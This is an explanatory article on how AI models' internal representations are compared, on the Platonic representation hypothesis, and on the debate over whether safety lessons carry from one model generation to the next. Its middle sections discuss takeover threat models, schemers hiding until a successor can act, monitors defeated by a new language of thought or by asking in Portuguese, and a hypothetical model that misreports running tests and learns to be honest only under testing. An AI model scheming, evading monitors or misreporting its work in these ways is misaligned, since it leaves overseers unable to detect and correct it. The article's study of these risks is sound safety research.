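# Convergence Among Frontier AI Models and Continuity Between Successive Model Generations

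## Representations, model generations and measures of similarity

Convergence is the claim that AI models of the same capability level become more alike as capability rises. Continuity is the claim that each model closely resembles its immediate predecessor in the respects that safety work relies on. Both claims matter for safety research on frontier models (the most capable models of their time), because much of that research involves studying an existing model to prepare for one that doesn't exist yet. Testing either claim requires a definition of "alike", and the usual measures of similarity give conflicting results more often than a newcomer would expect.

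### Vectors and distances

A neural network processes an input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it to the next. That vector is the model's representation of the input at that layer. A language model computes one vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one), so researchers often average over the tokens to get a single vector for a whole text, as Huh, Cheung and colleagues did in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024).

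Vectors in real models are long, and those in the standard version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, have 768 numbers at each layer. Two or three numbers are enough to show the idea, so here are short vectors for three sentences in two imaginary models, P and Q.

| Sentence | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| The cat is asleep. | (1, 1) | (3, 3, 0) |
| The cat is awake. | (1, −1) | (1, −1, 4) |
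| The bank raised interest rates. | (−2, 0) | (−4, −2, −4) |

P and Q arrange the three sentences in triangles of the same shape, even though their vectors have different lengths and the numbers in them look unrelated. In P, the two cat sentences are 2 apart, and each is about 3.16 from the bank sentence. In Q, the same distances are 6, 9.49 and 9.49, exactly three times as large, and the triangle is tilted in space.

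Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they wanted to compare brains with computer models. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry* that researchers can compute the distance between each system's representations of every pair of stimuli, then compare the two tables of distances. They don't have to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit of the computer model. In this sense, representational similarity is the extent to which two models represent the same inputs as alike and the same inputs as different.

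A measure of representational similarity has to ignore some changes to a representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the main candidates, which range from reordering the neurons, through rotating or uniformly rescaling the whole space, to applying any reversible linear map. Measures differ in how many of these changes they ignore.

### Three measures and what they ignore

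Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought centred kernel alignment (CKA) to neural networks, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used measures. Write one model's vectors as the rows of a table X and the other's as the rows of a table Y, with the same inputs in the same order. Subtract each column's average. Multiply every pair of rows in X together (the dot product), which gives a square table of similarities between inputs, and do the same for Y. The two square tables have the same size whatever the vector lengths, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between them when each is read as one long vector. For the simplest, linear version this works out as

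CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Models P and Q get exactly 1, because CKA ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

Centered kernel alignment is not unaffected by every reversible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues argued that a measure unaffected by all such maps would give the same score to any two representations whose vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs, barring degenerate cases. They also noted that networks trained from different random starting points tend to share their largest directions of variation, so it seemed worth taking the size of those directions into account.

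That choice can hide differences between models. Suppose model P loses its second number, so that both cat sentences become (1, 0) and the bank sentence stays at (−2, 0). The model no longer distinguishes a sleeping cat from a waking one, yet its CKA with the original P is 0.95. In the original P, the squares in the first column sum to 6 and those in the second to 2. CKA squares these sums, giving 36 and 4, so the lost direction made up a tenth of the total. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows more generally that CKA depends on the square of a direction's variance, so high-variance directions dominate.

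The effect also occurs in real models. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT and deleted its directions of variation one by one, smallest first. Only after they had deleted 97% of the directions did the CKA difference from the original layer exceed the difference between two BERT models that differ only in their random starting point. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the representations to judge whether a film review was positive had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. An older measure, which rotates one representation onto the other and adds up the remaining mismatch, passed the equivalent threshold earlier, after about 85% of the directions were gone, but accuracy had already fallen to about 70%.

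CKA can also understate similarity. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicated, redundant or unevenly scaled features can lower the raw score between models that match in substance. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and CKA can stay high even when a model has lost something small and useful.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score drops most of this information on purpose. For each input, find its k closest neighbours in each model, count how many the two models have in common, and divide by k:

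score for one input = (number of shared neighbours) / k

The final score is the average over all inputs. For example, suppose the query is "The cat is asleep" in a large collection of sentences, with k = 3. One model's nearest neighbours are "The cat is awake", "The dog is asleep" and "A kitten purred", and the other's are "The dog is asleep", "The cat is awake" and "The baby is asleep". They share two, so the score for this query is 2/3, or about 0.67. Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, which here gives 2/4. The two versions are easy to confuse. Huh and colleagues use a formula that divides by k, but a summary table in their paper describes the variant. Unrelated models will also share a few neighbours by luck, so a raw score should be compared with the score expected by chance.

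The score ignores the order of the neighbours, their distances, and everything outside the closest k. Huh and colleagues defend the last omission by arguing that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much. That seems fair if the question is whether models group things in similar ways. But a safety researcher may care more about the exact similarity between two inputs that are neighbours in every model, such as a sincere request and the same request made under a pretext. In the damaged model P, each cat sentence is still the other's nearest neighbour, so with k = 1 the score for these two sentences would not reveal the damage.

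Stitching asks whether one model can make use of another's representations. Take the early layers of model B and the late layers of model A, put a simple trainable map between them, freeze everything else, and train only the map. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure the result by a stitching penalty:

penalty = (lowest error of A's late layers fed by B's early layers through the map) − (error of A)

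The stitching map has to be simple, usually linear, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. To check that their map could not do this, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the early layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high. Unlike a CKA score, the penalty is measured in points of accuracy, so a penalty of three means that accuracy drops by three points when B's early layers are swapped in. The penalty also depends on the direction of the swap. Early layers from a wider image classifier improved a narrower one, but the reverse swap did not help.

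Stitching ignores features the task doesn't use, since the map can discard them. In one pair of image classifiers trained by quite different methods, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Bansal and colleagues saw this kind of result as an advantage of stitching, but it now looks more ambiguous. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched models for entirely different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into working image classifiers. A low penalty shows that the late layers can use what they receive, but not that the two models hold the same information. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failure to the standard method ignoring each model's invariances, which are the changes to an input that don't alter the model's response.

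Despite these faults, the measures pick up differences that ordinary test scores miss. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) studied 100 BERT models that were fine-tuned on the same language task and scored almost the same on it. On a harder test, some of them failed badly because they had learned to rely on overlapping words. Brown and colleagues took the ten best and ten worst models and joined the early layers of one directly to the late layers of another, with no map between them. Joins in the early layers barely reduced accuracy. Past about three quarters of the way up, joining a good model to a bad one reduced accuracy a lot, but joining two of the same kind still did not. CKA separated the two groups in the same layers. Both methods found the difference using only data from the original task.

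### Tools that fit one model

Much safety work on a model's internals uses tools that researchers build specifically for that model, and continuity is largely a question of whether those tools still work on the next model.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as whether a review is positive, from a model's representations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's representations to change its behaviour. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) made a steering vector by subtracting the average representation of English text from that of text in another language, and used it to switch the language of the model's answers.

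A sparse autoencoder breaks representations into many features, few of them active at once. It turns a vector x into a much longer list of non-negative activations, f = σ(xW + b), where σ sets most entries to zero. It then rebuilds x as a sum of one direction per active feature. A circuit is the set of model components that together carry out a particular task, such as continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

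All but the circuit are tied directly to one model's coordinates, as the imaginary models show. In P, a probe for "asleep or awake" just reads the second number, which is 1, −1, and 0 for the bank. In Q the second number is 3, −1 and −2, which is wrong for the bank. Q still contains the information, because its first number, plus twice the second, minus twice the third, gives 9, −9 and 0. The CKA of 1 guarantees that a working probe exists in Q, but the probe still has to be found. The damaged P has a CKA of 0.95 but no longer contains the information a probe would need.

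### Checkpoints, size series and generations

Papers that compare "later" or "larger" models mean one of several things by it, and results often travel between them without much argument.

Checkpoints are saved states of a single model during one training run, so they share an architecture, size and data source and differ only in the amount of training. Bansal and colleagues stitched an image classifier's early layers, saved after 40, 80 and 160 passes through the data, onto its own late layers from pass 80. The early layers saved later in training worked with those late layers and performed better, which is strong evidence that representations remain compatible as training continues within a run.

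A size series is a set of models from one family that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes. Brown and colleagues call this a "scaling family" and give the example of Pythia, a family of open language models that starts at 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Pythia models share their training data and differ in width and depth, so a larger one is not the successor of a smaller one.

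A model generation is one step in a developer's sequence of main models, and a lineage is the whole sequence under one family name. Meta's Llama and Llama 3 belong to one lineage. From one generation to the next, a developer may change the size, the data, the architecture and the later training (the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests) all at once. If a probe stops working on the new model, comparing the two models isn't enough to identify which change was responsible. A result from a size series bears only on the change in size. Applying it to generations requires a further argument that the other three changes matter little, or at least don't interact badly with size.

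The two claims also concern different pairs of models. Convergence is about similarity between contemporaries, such as the current models of two rival developers, while continuity is about similarity between a model and its successor. When Huh and colleagues expect the next generation of models to be "even more aligned with each other", they are comparing next-generation models with one another. If two developers' current models have a similarity score of 0.5 and their next models score 0.7, the developers' models have converged, whether each new model scores 0.9 or 0.3 against its own predecessor. Two models from a size series do not fit either comparison exactly, because they are usually released together but differ in capability.

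Inferring continuity between successive generations from convergence among models requires an extra premise. The obvious candidate is that all lineages approach a single representation, but even then the change from one generation to the next might not be small.

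## The dispute over learning from one model to the next

Researchers at AI companies often work by iterative alignment: they find and fix safety problems in each model and carry the lessons to the next. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, gave the reasoning in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 news article: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." That works only if continuity holds, meaning that the models also change in small steps, at least in the respects the safeguards rely on.

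A public argument about whether that will stay true up to systems far more capable than people began in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond humans at almost everything) built with anything like present methods will wipe out humanity.

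### Barak's sequence of models

Boaz Barak, who works on OpenAI's alignment team and teaches computer science at Harvard, co-wrote the stitching study of image classifiers described earlier. He replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a post of quick impressions. He objected that they treat a continuous process as binary. AI abilities have grown fast but without breaks, and different skills pass the human level at different times, so Barak expects no single moment when AI becomes superhuman. He expects accidents of growing size long before an AI could kill everyone, and each would give researchers something to learn from.

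Barak clarified this in the comments under the post. A commenter asked whether he meant that success on problems A, B and C would let researchers predict how they would do on a separate problem D, an AI that tries to take over. Barak answered that the problems form a sequence, A₁, A₂, and so on, and that the task at each point is to generalise from A₁ through Aₙ to Aₙ₊₁. He said the models also form a sequence, M₁, M₂, and so on, with no clear point at which one becomes a superintelligence. In cybersecurity, for example, he expected AI to match a top individual expert, then a top hacking team, then the best national agencies, with real gaps between those levels.

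Learning from one model to the next is reasoning by induction, and it works only if lessons from model n carry over to model n + 1. Suppose a lesson has a 95% chance of carrying over at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it carries over ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For most of the sequence, a developer who sees a lesson fail can recover by learning a new one. Another commenter pointed out that once the models are strong enough, the developer faces the risk again with each new model but can't recover from a single failure, so having aligned last year's system doesn't help if this year's system gets away.

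Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job in December 2025 believing current strategies would be enough, takes the optimistic side. In Transformer's article, Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and recover, because no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Garriga-Alonso expects this because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been very smooth. These are reasons to think developers will survive their failures, but they don't show that a lesson from one failure will apply to the next model.

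### Before and after

In a reply under Barak's post, Yudkowsky distinguished a condition in which "you can observe your failures and learn from them" from one in which "failure kills the observer". Yudkowsky and Soares call these Before and After. Yudkowsky wrote that moving continuously from one to the other does not remove the need to generalise across them.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, gives the fuller version of this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing Bob, a co-worker, for the job of dictator of a country by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can remove him, so his behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. In the same way, the AI that researchers can safely test sees no realistic chance of overpowering everyone, while the AI that has to be safe does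 see one.

Researchers could try to simulate the second situation by feeding an AI false evidence that it has a chance to take over and watching what happens inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that applying the results to the real case requires a theory of how the AI's mind works, and that nobody can test that theory under the real conditions until it's too late to correct it. They add that an AI's mind is likely to change a good deal as it approaches superintelligence, and that if it builds smarter successors, their internals will probably differ from those researchers have studied. So applying any lesson from Before to After relies on an untested theory of how minds change in between.

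A commenter gave a numerical example of how a gradual change could produce a sudden one. In the example, an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI acts once the estimate reaches 23%. Its developer sees nothing wrong for 22 days. On day 23 the AI attempts a takeover, and the developer gets no further chance to adjust. A cautious developer might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it makes its attempt on day 18, when the true chance is 18%. If the attempt fails, the developer can study it. But the developer has to accept that 18% chance of losing control, and nobody knows that the threshold is 23% or even that a threshold exists.

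Barak disputes several assumptions in this picture. He argues that "taking over" is vague, since an AI could take over a company, a small country or a large one, and that hacking and designing biological weapons are separate abilities that will mature at different times. There will also be many copies of each model and several companies with similar models, so even if every copy calculates correctly, developers would catch some of them in the act. Barak replied that there will be many generations of Bobs, first as interns, then as managers, then perhaps as mayor of a real town. The bad scenario would require all of them to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds that unlikely, though not impossible, and thinks humanity is more likely to have many chances to solve the problem and fail every time.

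Barak wrote that present alignment methods won't scale and that new ones are needed. His disagreement is over whether researchers will get useful warning. He added that the lessons from current models might not apply if superintelligence came from a completely different approach instead of from scaling up current AI. In that case, he argued, it is probably further off and current development is less risky. A commenter replied that both could happen, with companies scaling up today's methods until some new technique is added to them.

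Leike is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on this point than his remark at the start of this section might suggest. In the same article he says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems to be particularly likely when AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the range of things it could do, including hiding its actions, widens so much at that point. So someone can believe in both incremental safeguards and a threshold.

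### Misbehaviour that grows without showing

Barak argued that the propensity to act covertly and pursue misaligned goals may grow, shrink or stay the same from one model to the next, but that it will change continuously, and that researchers will be able to observe it well before superintelligence. They would miss it only if some model Mₙ developed covert goals, cared only about taking over the world, identified with future models, and therefore waited for a successor Mₙ₊ₖ to act.

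Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the waiting is less far-fetched if scheming models are allies. (A scheming model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.) Suppose Mₙ doesn't mind whether it or a later model takes over. Suppose also that every schemer above some capability level X can reliably wait undetected, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. The schemers they can catch may also be unrepresentative because they are the ones that can't hide. Greenblatt thinks researchers may be able to work around these problems, for example by deliberately creating schemers that do not share each other's goals. He broadly agrees with Barak that scheming can be studied in advance, but expects the work to be easy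 to get wrong, especially if rushed.

Barak conceded in his reply that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study. He still thought studies of current models would yield useful insights, possibly including that the problem is getting worse with scale and has no good solution yet.

Other objections concerned the measurements. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, agreed that progress would be fairly continuous, though fast, but wrote that tests catch only some kinds of misalignment, so models may appear more aligned while the undetected kinds get worse. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming predicted that the rate of observed misbehaviour will go to zero as models get better at recognising tests and developers train against the misbehaviour they see, and that this will look like progress.

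A little arithmetic shows why this is a problem for Barak even if he is right about continuity. What a developer observes is roughly

observed rate = (rate of misbehaviour) × (share of it that the developer notices)

If a model misbehaves on 1% of tasks and its developer notices half of the cases, the observed rate is 0.5%. Suppose that over the next few generations the rate of misbehaviour rises smoothly to 4% while the share noticed falls smoothly to 5%. The observed rate is then 0.2%. Misbehaviour has quadrupled without any sudden jump, but the published figure has more than halved. Barak can count on early warning only if developers keep noticing a similar share of cases as models improve, and smooth growth in capabilities is not evidence that they will.

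### Cliffs and steep slopes

Jan Kulveit described the underlying disagreement in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), arguing that much of the dispute about AI safety comes down to whether people expect true jumps or only steep stretches. A true jump is like a step function, which goes from 0 to 1 at a single point, while a steep curve can look the same from a distance but has points in between.

Those points matter for alignment. If there is a true jump, systems fall into two kinds, such as weak ones that can't help with alignment and strong ones that could help but would kill their makers. Lessons from the weak kind don't apply to the strong kind. If there is only a steep slope, there will also be intermediate systems, such as fairly general ones that still plan badly, or deceptive ones that are bad at deceiving. Researchers then get more than one try, and they may be able to align one system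 and use it to help keep its successor aligned. Kulveit's example is a developer that keeps testing a model on a set of "tripwire" tasks designed to bring out deception. A model doesn't go from hopeless at deception to lethal in one training step, so the developer can notice when its ability to deceive starts improving faster and slow down or stop.

Developers don't build a model at every point on the curve, however, and this limits how much comfort they can take from continuity in the mathematical sense. Let the share of tasks on which a model deceives its users depend on its capability c as

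f(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − 5)))

This is continuous whatever positive value k takes. With k = 1, models released at c = 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 deceive on about 18%, 38%, 62% and 82% of tasks, and a developer can follow the trend. With k = 20, the model at 4.5 deceives on about one task in 22,000 and the model at 5.5 on all but one in 22,000. The slope is still continuous, but both releases missed it. Learning from one model to the next requires a limit on how steep the curve can be, relative to the distance between releases. A reader of Kulveit's post raised this possibility under its mathematical name, Lipschitz continuity, which means that

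|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

for some fixed number L. If L times the distance between two releases is small, the two models have to behave similarly. Nobody in the dispute offers an estimate of L for deception, or for anything else that safety depends on.

Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what it is measured against. Kulveit distinguishes continuity in calendar time from continuity in the effort spent on learning. A system's abilities may rise smoothly with the amount of training but seem to jump from one month to the next if a lot of training happens at once. Barak considers AI systems that train their own successors. If one model took eight months to train, the next four, the one after that two, and so on, the whole series would take sixteen months, which is fast but not instantaneous. The time available to study each model would also halve at every step, and small steps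 would not be enough if researchers had only weeks to learn from each model.

Kulveit says that continuity does not imply safety. He argues that people could align individual systems almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand. He thinks continuity makes some disaster scenarios less likely and others more likely. He also doubts that the disagreement will end soon, because he thinks it comes less from observations about AI than from habits of mathematical thinking built up over a lifetime.

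### The dispute over Collier's review

The same question came up in *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) for the magazine Asterisk. Collier found many of the book's premises unexplained and tied its argument to an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves itself. A reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, rejected that link. It argued that a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt might teach people something but would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

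Collier accepted the correction about the explosion but kept the narrower claim that the book's scenario requires a radical break between the dangerous AI and its predecessors. In the scenario, engineers set a fictional AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. It develops a plan to escape and something like a new language of thought, which its developer's monitoring tools can't follow. Collier argued that if Sable's abilities are new, the story does depend on a jump. If they are stronger versions of what AI models did in 2024 and 2025, it's unclear why studying those models wouldn't help contain Sable.

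One defender of the book answered that Sable differed from earlier models only in degree. Earlier models had already reasoned about how to avoid retraining, and Sable had three technical advances, about as many as separated real model generations. Its monitoring failed for an ordinary reason, which the book illustrates with an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing thunderbolts. The alarm might work in both English and Spanish, but it would miss the same subject once the thinker moved on to electricity and air pressure. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale with real models. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users were still finding that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the training.

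Another commenter went further, arguing that a monitoring tool can fail without any gain in the model's ability. A monitor with no sense of humour, for example, could misread a model that starts to use sarcasm, even if the model is no cleverer than before. If that's right, steady growth in test scores is very weak evidence that monitoring still works, and a third answer to Collier's dilemma is that abilities can be continuous while the tool breaks.

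Collier's strongest point still holds. The book claims that present methods *will* fail, but a list of past failures shows only that they *might*, and supervision has also worked in many cases. Collier would accept that the chance of catastrophe is unacceptably high, but to show that it is certain, the book would need an argument, not just a parable, that every safeguard fails at some level of intelligence.

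### What has to stay the same for a lesson to carry over

Under Barak's post, a commenter compared the move from Before to After to shipping a machine from America to Australia, where it usually still works because the two places are similar in the respects that matter to it. Another commenter replied that an AI that could win has a reason to defect that a weaker AI lacks. Neither said which respects matter for a safety lesson, but there are at least four: the failure itself, the internal mechanism behind it, the tool that detects it, and the fix.

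Suppose testers check a computer's logs and find that Mₙ, a model that writes software, sometimes reports running a test when it hasn't. They also find that Mₙ internally represents these reports as false while writing them, and they train a probe to detect that signal. Before moving on to the next model, Mₙ₊₁, they retrain Mₙ, rewarding it for admitting to skipped tests, until the logs and the probe both show almost no false reports.

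- **The failure can change.** Mₙ₊₁ makes only true statements, but leaves out the test that went badly. If testers instruct it to lie, the old signal appears and the old probe detects it. In normal use the probe finds nothing, because the model now misleads people without stating anything false.
- **The mechanism can change.** Mₙ₊₁ makes the same false reports, but because it has lost track of which tests it ran. The probe still measures correctly whether the model represents a statement as false. It stays silent because the model doesn't.
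- **The tool can stop working.** Mₙ₊₁ makes the same false reports for the same reason, but the signal now lies along a different direction, as it did for the imaginary models P and Q earlier. The old probe's scores are meaningless. This is probably the cheapest of the four to repair, since the testers can train a new probe on reports they have checked against the logs.
- **The fix can stop working.** The failure, the signal and the probe are all as before, but Mₙ₊₁ can tell a test from real work. The same retraining teaches it to be honest only in tests. A probe that runs during real work would still catch it.

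The probe gives a low score after a success, but also when the failure or its mechanism changes, and it may do so when the tool breaks. The testers can tell these cases apart only because they have the logs, which don't depend on the probe. This seems the best way to understand Yudkowsky and Soares's worry. As long as developers can check their tools against an independent record, they can discover that a lesson has failed to carry over and learn another. They can't do so if there is no such record of a failure, or if the failure leaves nobody to read it.

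A high CKA between Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ would not guarantee any of the four, for the reason that the damaged model P illustrated.

None of these arguments depends on different developers' models resembling one another. Barak mentions that the models in his sequence may come from different companies, but his argument holds equally if each company learns only from its own earlier models. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with one AI, or its successors, under new conditions, and Leike was speaking of "our models". Even Greenblatt's allied schemers need only share goals, which two models can do while representing the world quite differently. The idea that rival developers' models are approaching a common endpoint comes from a separate line of research.

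## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, all then at MIT, proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the work began in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Larger models trained on more data were getting better at many tasks at once, and nobody could say why. Huh, a graduate student in Isola's lab, began meeting with the other three to discuss how scaling affects a model's representations. A year later they decided to review the evidence that representations were becoming more alike and to make a case for where the trend was heading.

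### The claim

Huh and colleagues claim that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even on different kinds of data such as pictures and text, are approaching one shared representation, and that this representation is a statistical model of how likely events in the world are to occur together. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside, with the models as the prisoners and their training data as the shadows.

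The hypothesis builds on the stitching study by Bansal and colleagues, who described two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that perform equally well can be completely different inside. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Huh and colleagues accept the second scenario and add that the shared representations reflect the world that produced the networks' data.

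The hypothesis combines several claims that could be true or false separately. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that models share some structure from the claims that the shared structure is growing, that it represents the world accurately, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. Models could share structure without becoming more alike. They could also converge on the same mistakes if they all learn from the same internet. The experiments in the 2024 paper mostly test whether similarity grows with ability, and the hypothesized endpoint is an extrapolation from that growth.

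### Seventy-eight vision models

Earlier, narrower comparisons had already shown signs of the trend. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* cites a 2018 finding that networks which generalise well to new data resemble one another more than overfitted networks do, and a 2019 finding that wider networks learn more similar representations. Huh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a more varied set of 78 image models: 17 vision transformers ranging from "tiny" to "giant", 60 networks of an older design (ResNets), and one untrained network. The ResNets had learned by contrastive training, which teaches a model to give related images similar vectors. Almost every one had learned from its own image collection, and many of those collections were synthetic.

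They measured competence on the 19 classification tasks of the VTAB benchmark. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on the model's representations. They counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models, so if the best model scored 90%, the others needed 72%. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and calculated the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using k = 10 and 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of scene photographs.

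The groups that solved more tasks had higher average scores. Huh and colleagues also mapped the models, using −log(score) as the distance between each pair, so two models that share half their neighbours are 0.69 apart and two that share a tenth are 2.30 apart. They wrote that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way," because the strong models formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were more spread out.

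The experiment shows that strong models in a varied collection resemble one another more than weak ones do, but not that competence causes the resemblance. The models also differed in size, architecture and training data, and these differences were mixed up with competence. Two small networks that learned from different synthetic images might well differ because of the images alone, and large transformers have a lot in common besides being good at VTAB.

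### Pictures and captions

Models trained on the same data might become alike because they pick up its quirks. Convergence between models trained on entirely different kinds of data would be better evidence that they are learning something about the world, so the second experiment compared vision models with language models.

Vision and language models take different inputs, so Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then used a mutual nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) to measure how closely each picture's neighbours among the pictures matched its caption's neighbours among the captions. For example, a photograph of a harbour raises the score if its nearest neighbours are photographs of ships and its caption's nearest neighbours are the captions of those same photographs.

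Huh and colleagues used five vision models and 11 language models, according to Quanta Magazine. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and each was rated by how well it predicted a separate body of web text. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of the language model with every layer of the vision model and kept the highest score. This gives models with more layers more chances at a high score, which later re-tests correct for.

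Similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability. Yao and Feucht (2024) point out in *Universality*, their course notes on the paper, that in the comparison with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without text, the smallest BLOOM model had the worst language performance and the lowest similarity, while the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA had the best performance and the highest similarity. Better vision models were also more similar to language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text, was more similar than the others, as expected, but its similarity fell after fine-tuning on an ordinary image classification task.

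The highest score was 0.16, on a scale that goes up to 1, so even the best pairing agreed on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. In their section on limitations, Huh and colleagues ask whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment, with the rest being noise, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain, and they leave the question open. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), a re-test of the hypothesis, puts the score expected by chance in this set-up at about 0.0098 (10 divided by 1,024), which makes 0.16 about 16 times chance. These numbers support a trend towards alignment better than they support eventual convergence, because a rise from very little to 0.16 could level off anywhere.

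Huh and colleagues also found that language models more similar to DINOv2 did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. The relationship was linear for common sense. The correlation would be expected if the models were approaching an accurate picture of the world, but it would also appear if general ability raised both similarity and test scores.

The trend depended heavily on the choice of measure. Their first attempts used CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. When they varied the size of the neighbourhood, the trend was clearest for small neighbourhoods and less conclusive for large ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main criticism, arguing that the hypothesis claims one of the strongest kinds of agreement two representations can have, but its evidence comes from one of the weaker kinds.

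### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues explain convergence by going through the parts of the usual training problem:

f* = the f in F that minimises (average of L(f, x) over the training data) + R(f)

Here F is the set of functions that a model of a given size and design can compute, L is the error on an input x, and R is any pressure towards simplicity. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that, as models and data grow, each of these parts pushes models towards the same representation.

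The multitask scaling hypothesis concerns L and the data. Every task a model has to do rules out some representations. In the earlier three-sentence example, a model that only has to distinguish sentences about cats from sentences about banks can give both cat sentences the same vector, but it can't if it also has to tell whether the cat is asleep. Any representation that works for both tasks also works for the first, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of workable representations. Predicting the next word of internet text amounts to doing a huge variety of tasks, so the set that remains for a good language model should be small.

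The argument supports the claim that there are fewer solutions more firmly than the claim that there is only one, because a small set of solutions can still contain very different ones. Tasks constrain which things a model must be able to tell apart, but they do little to constrain how far apart it represents them.

The capacity hypothesis concerns F, the set of functions a model can represent. Suppose there is one best representation for a given objective. A small model may be unable to compute it and will learn the closest approximation it can, which depends on its architecture. A curve drawn with three straight lines looks quite different from the same curve drawn with three flat steps, but with a thousand of each the two are hard to tell apart. Similarly, larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, whatever their architecture, and therefore more likely to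 learn similar representations. This assumes that a single best representation exists, that there is enough data to identify it, and that models with different objectives have similar optima.

The simplicity bias hypothesis addresses a problem with the other two hypotheses, which is that two models can give the same outputs and still work differently inside. Huh and colleagues say it's reasonable to suppose that a model with a million parameters detects a dog using quite different representations from a model with a billion. A bigger model also has more ways of computing any given answer, so size alone could make models more varied. They argue that neural networks favour simple solutions, partly because developers add explicit penalties during training and partly because of how the networks learn, and that this preference gets stronger with size. Large models would then settle on the simplest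 solutions, of which there are few.

Neither experiment can separate these causes, because bigger models usually train on more data too. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause in the data instead. They invented pairs of artificial languages whose grammars share upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and surface form. Separate small language models, each trained on one language, represented translated sentences similarly, especially in their middle layers. The similarity was stronger when the languages shared more levels, but it was never complete, because a model still needs the surface details of its own language to predict the next word. This supports the idea that shared structure in the world produces shared structure in models.

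### What the common representation would be

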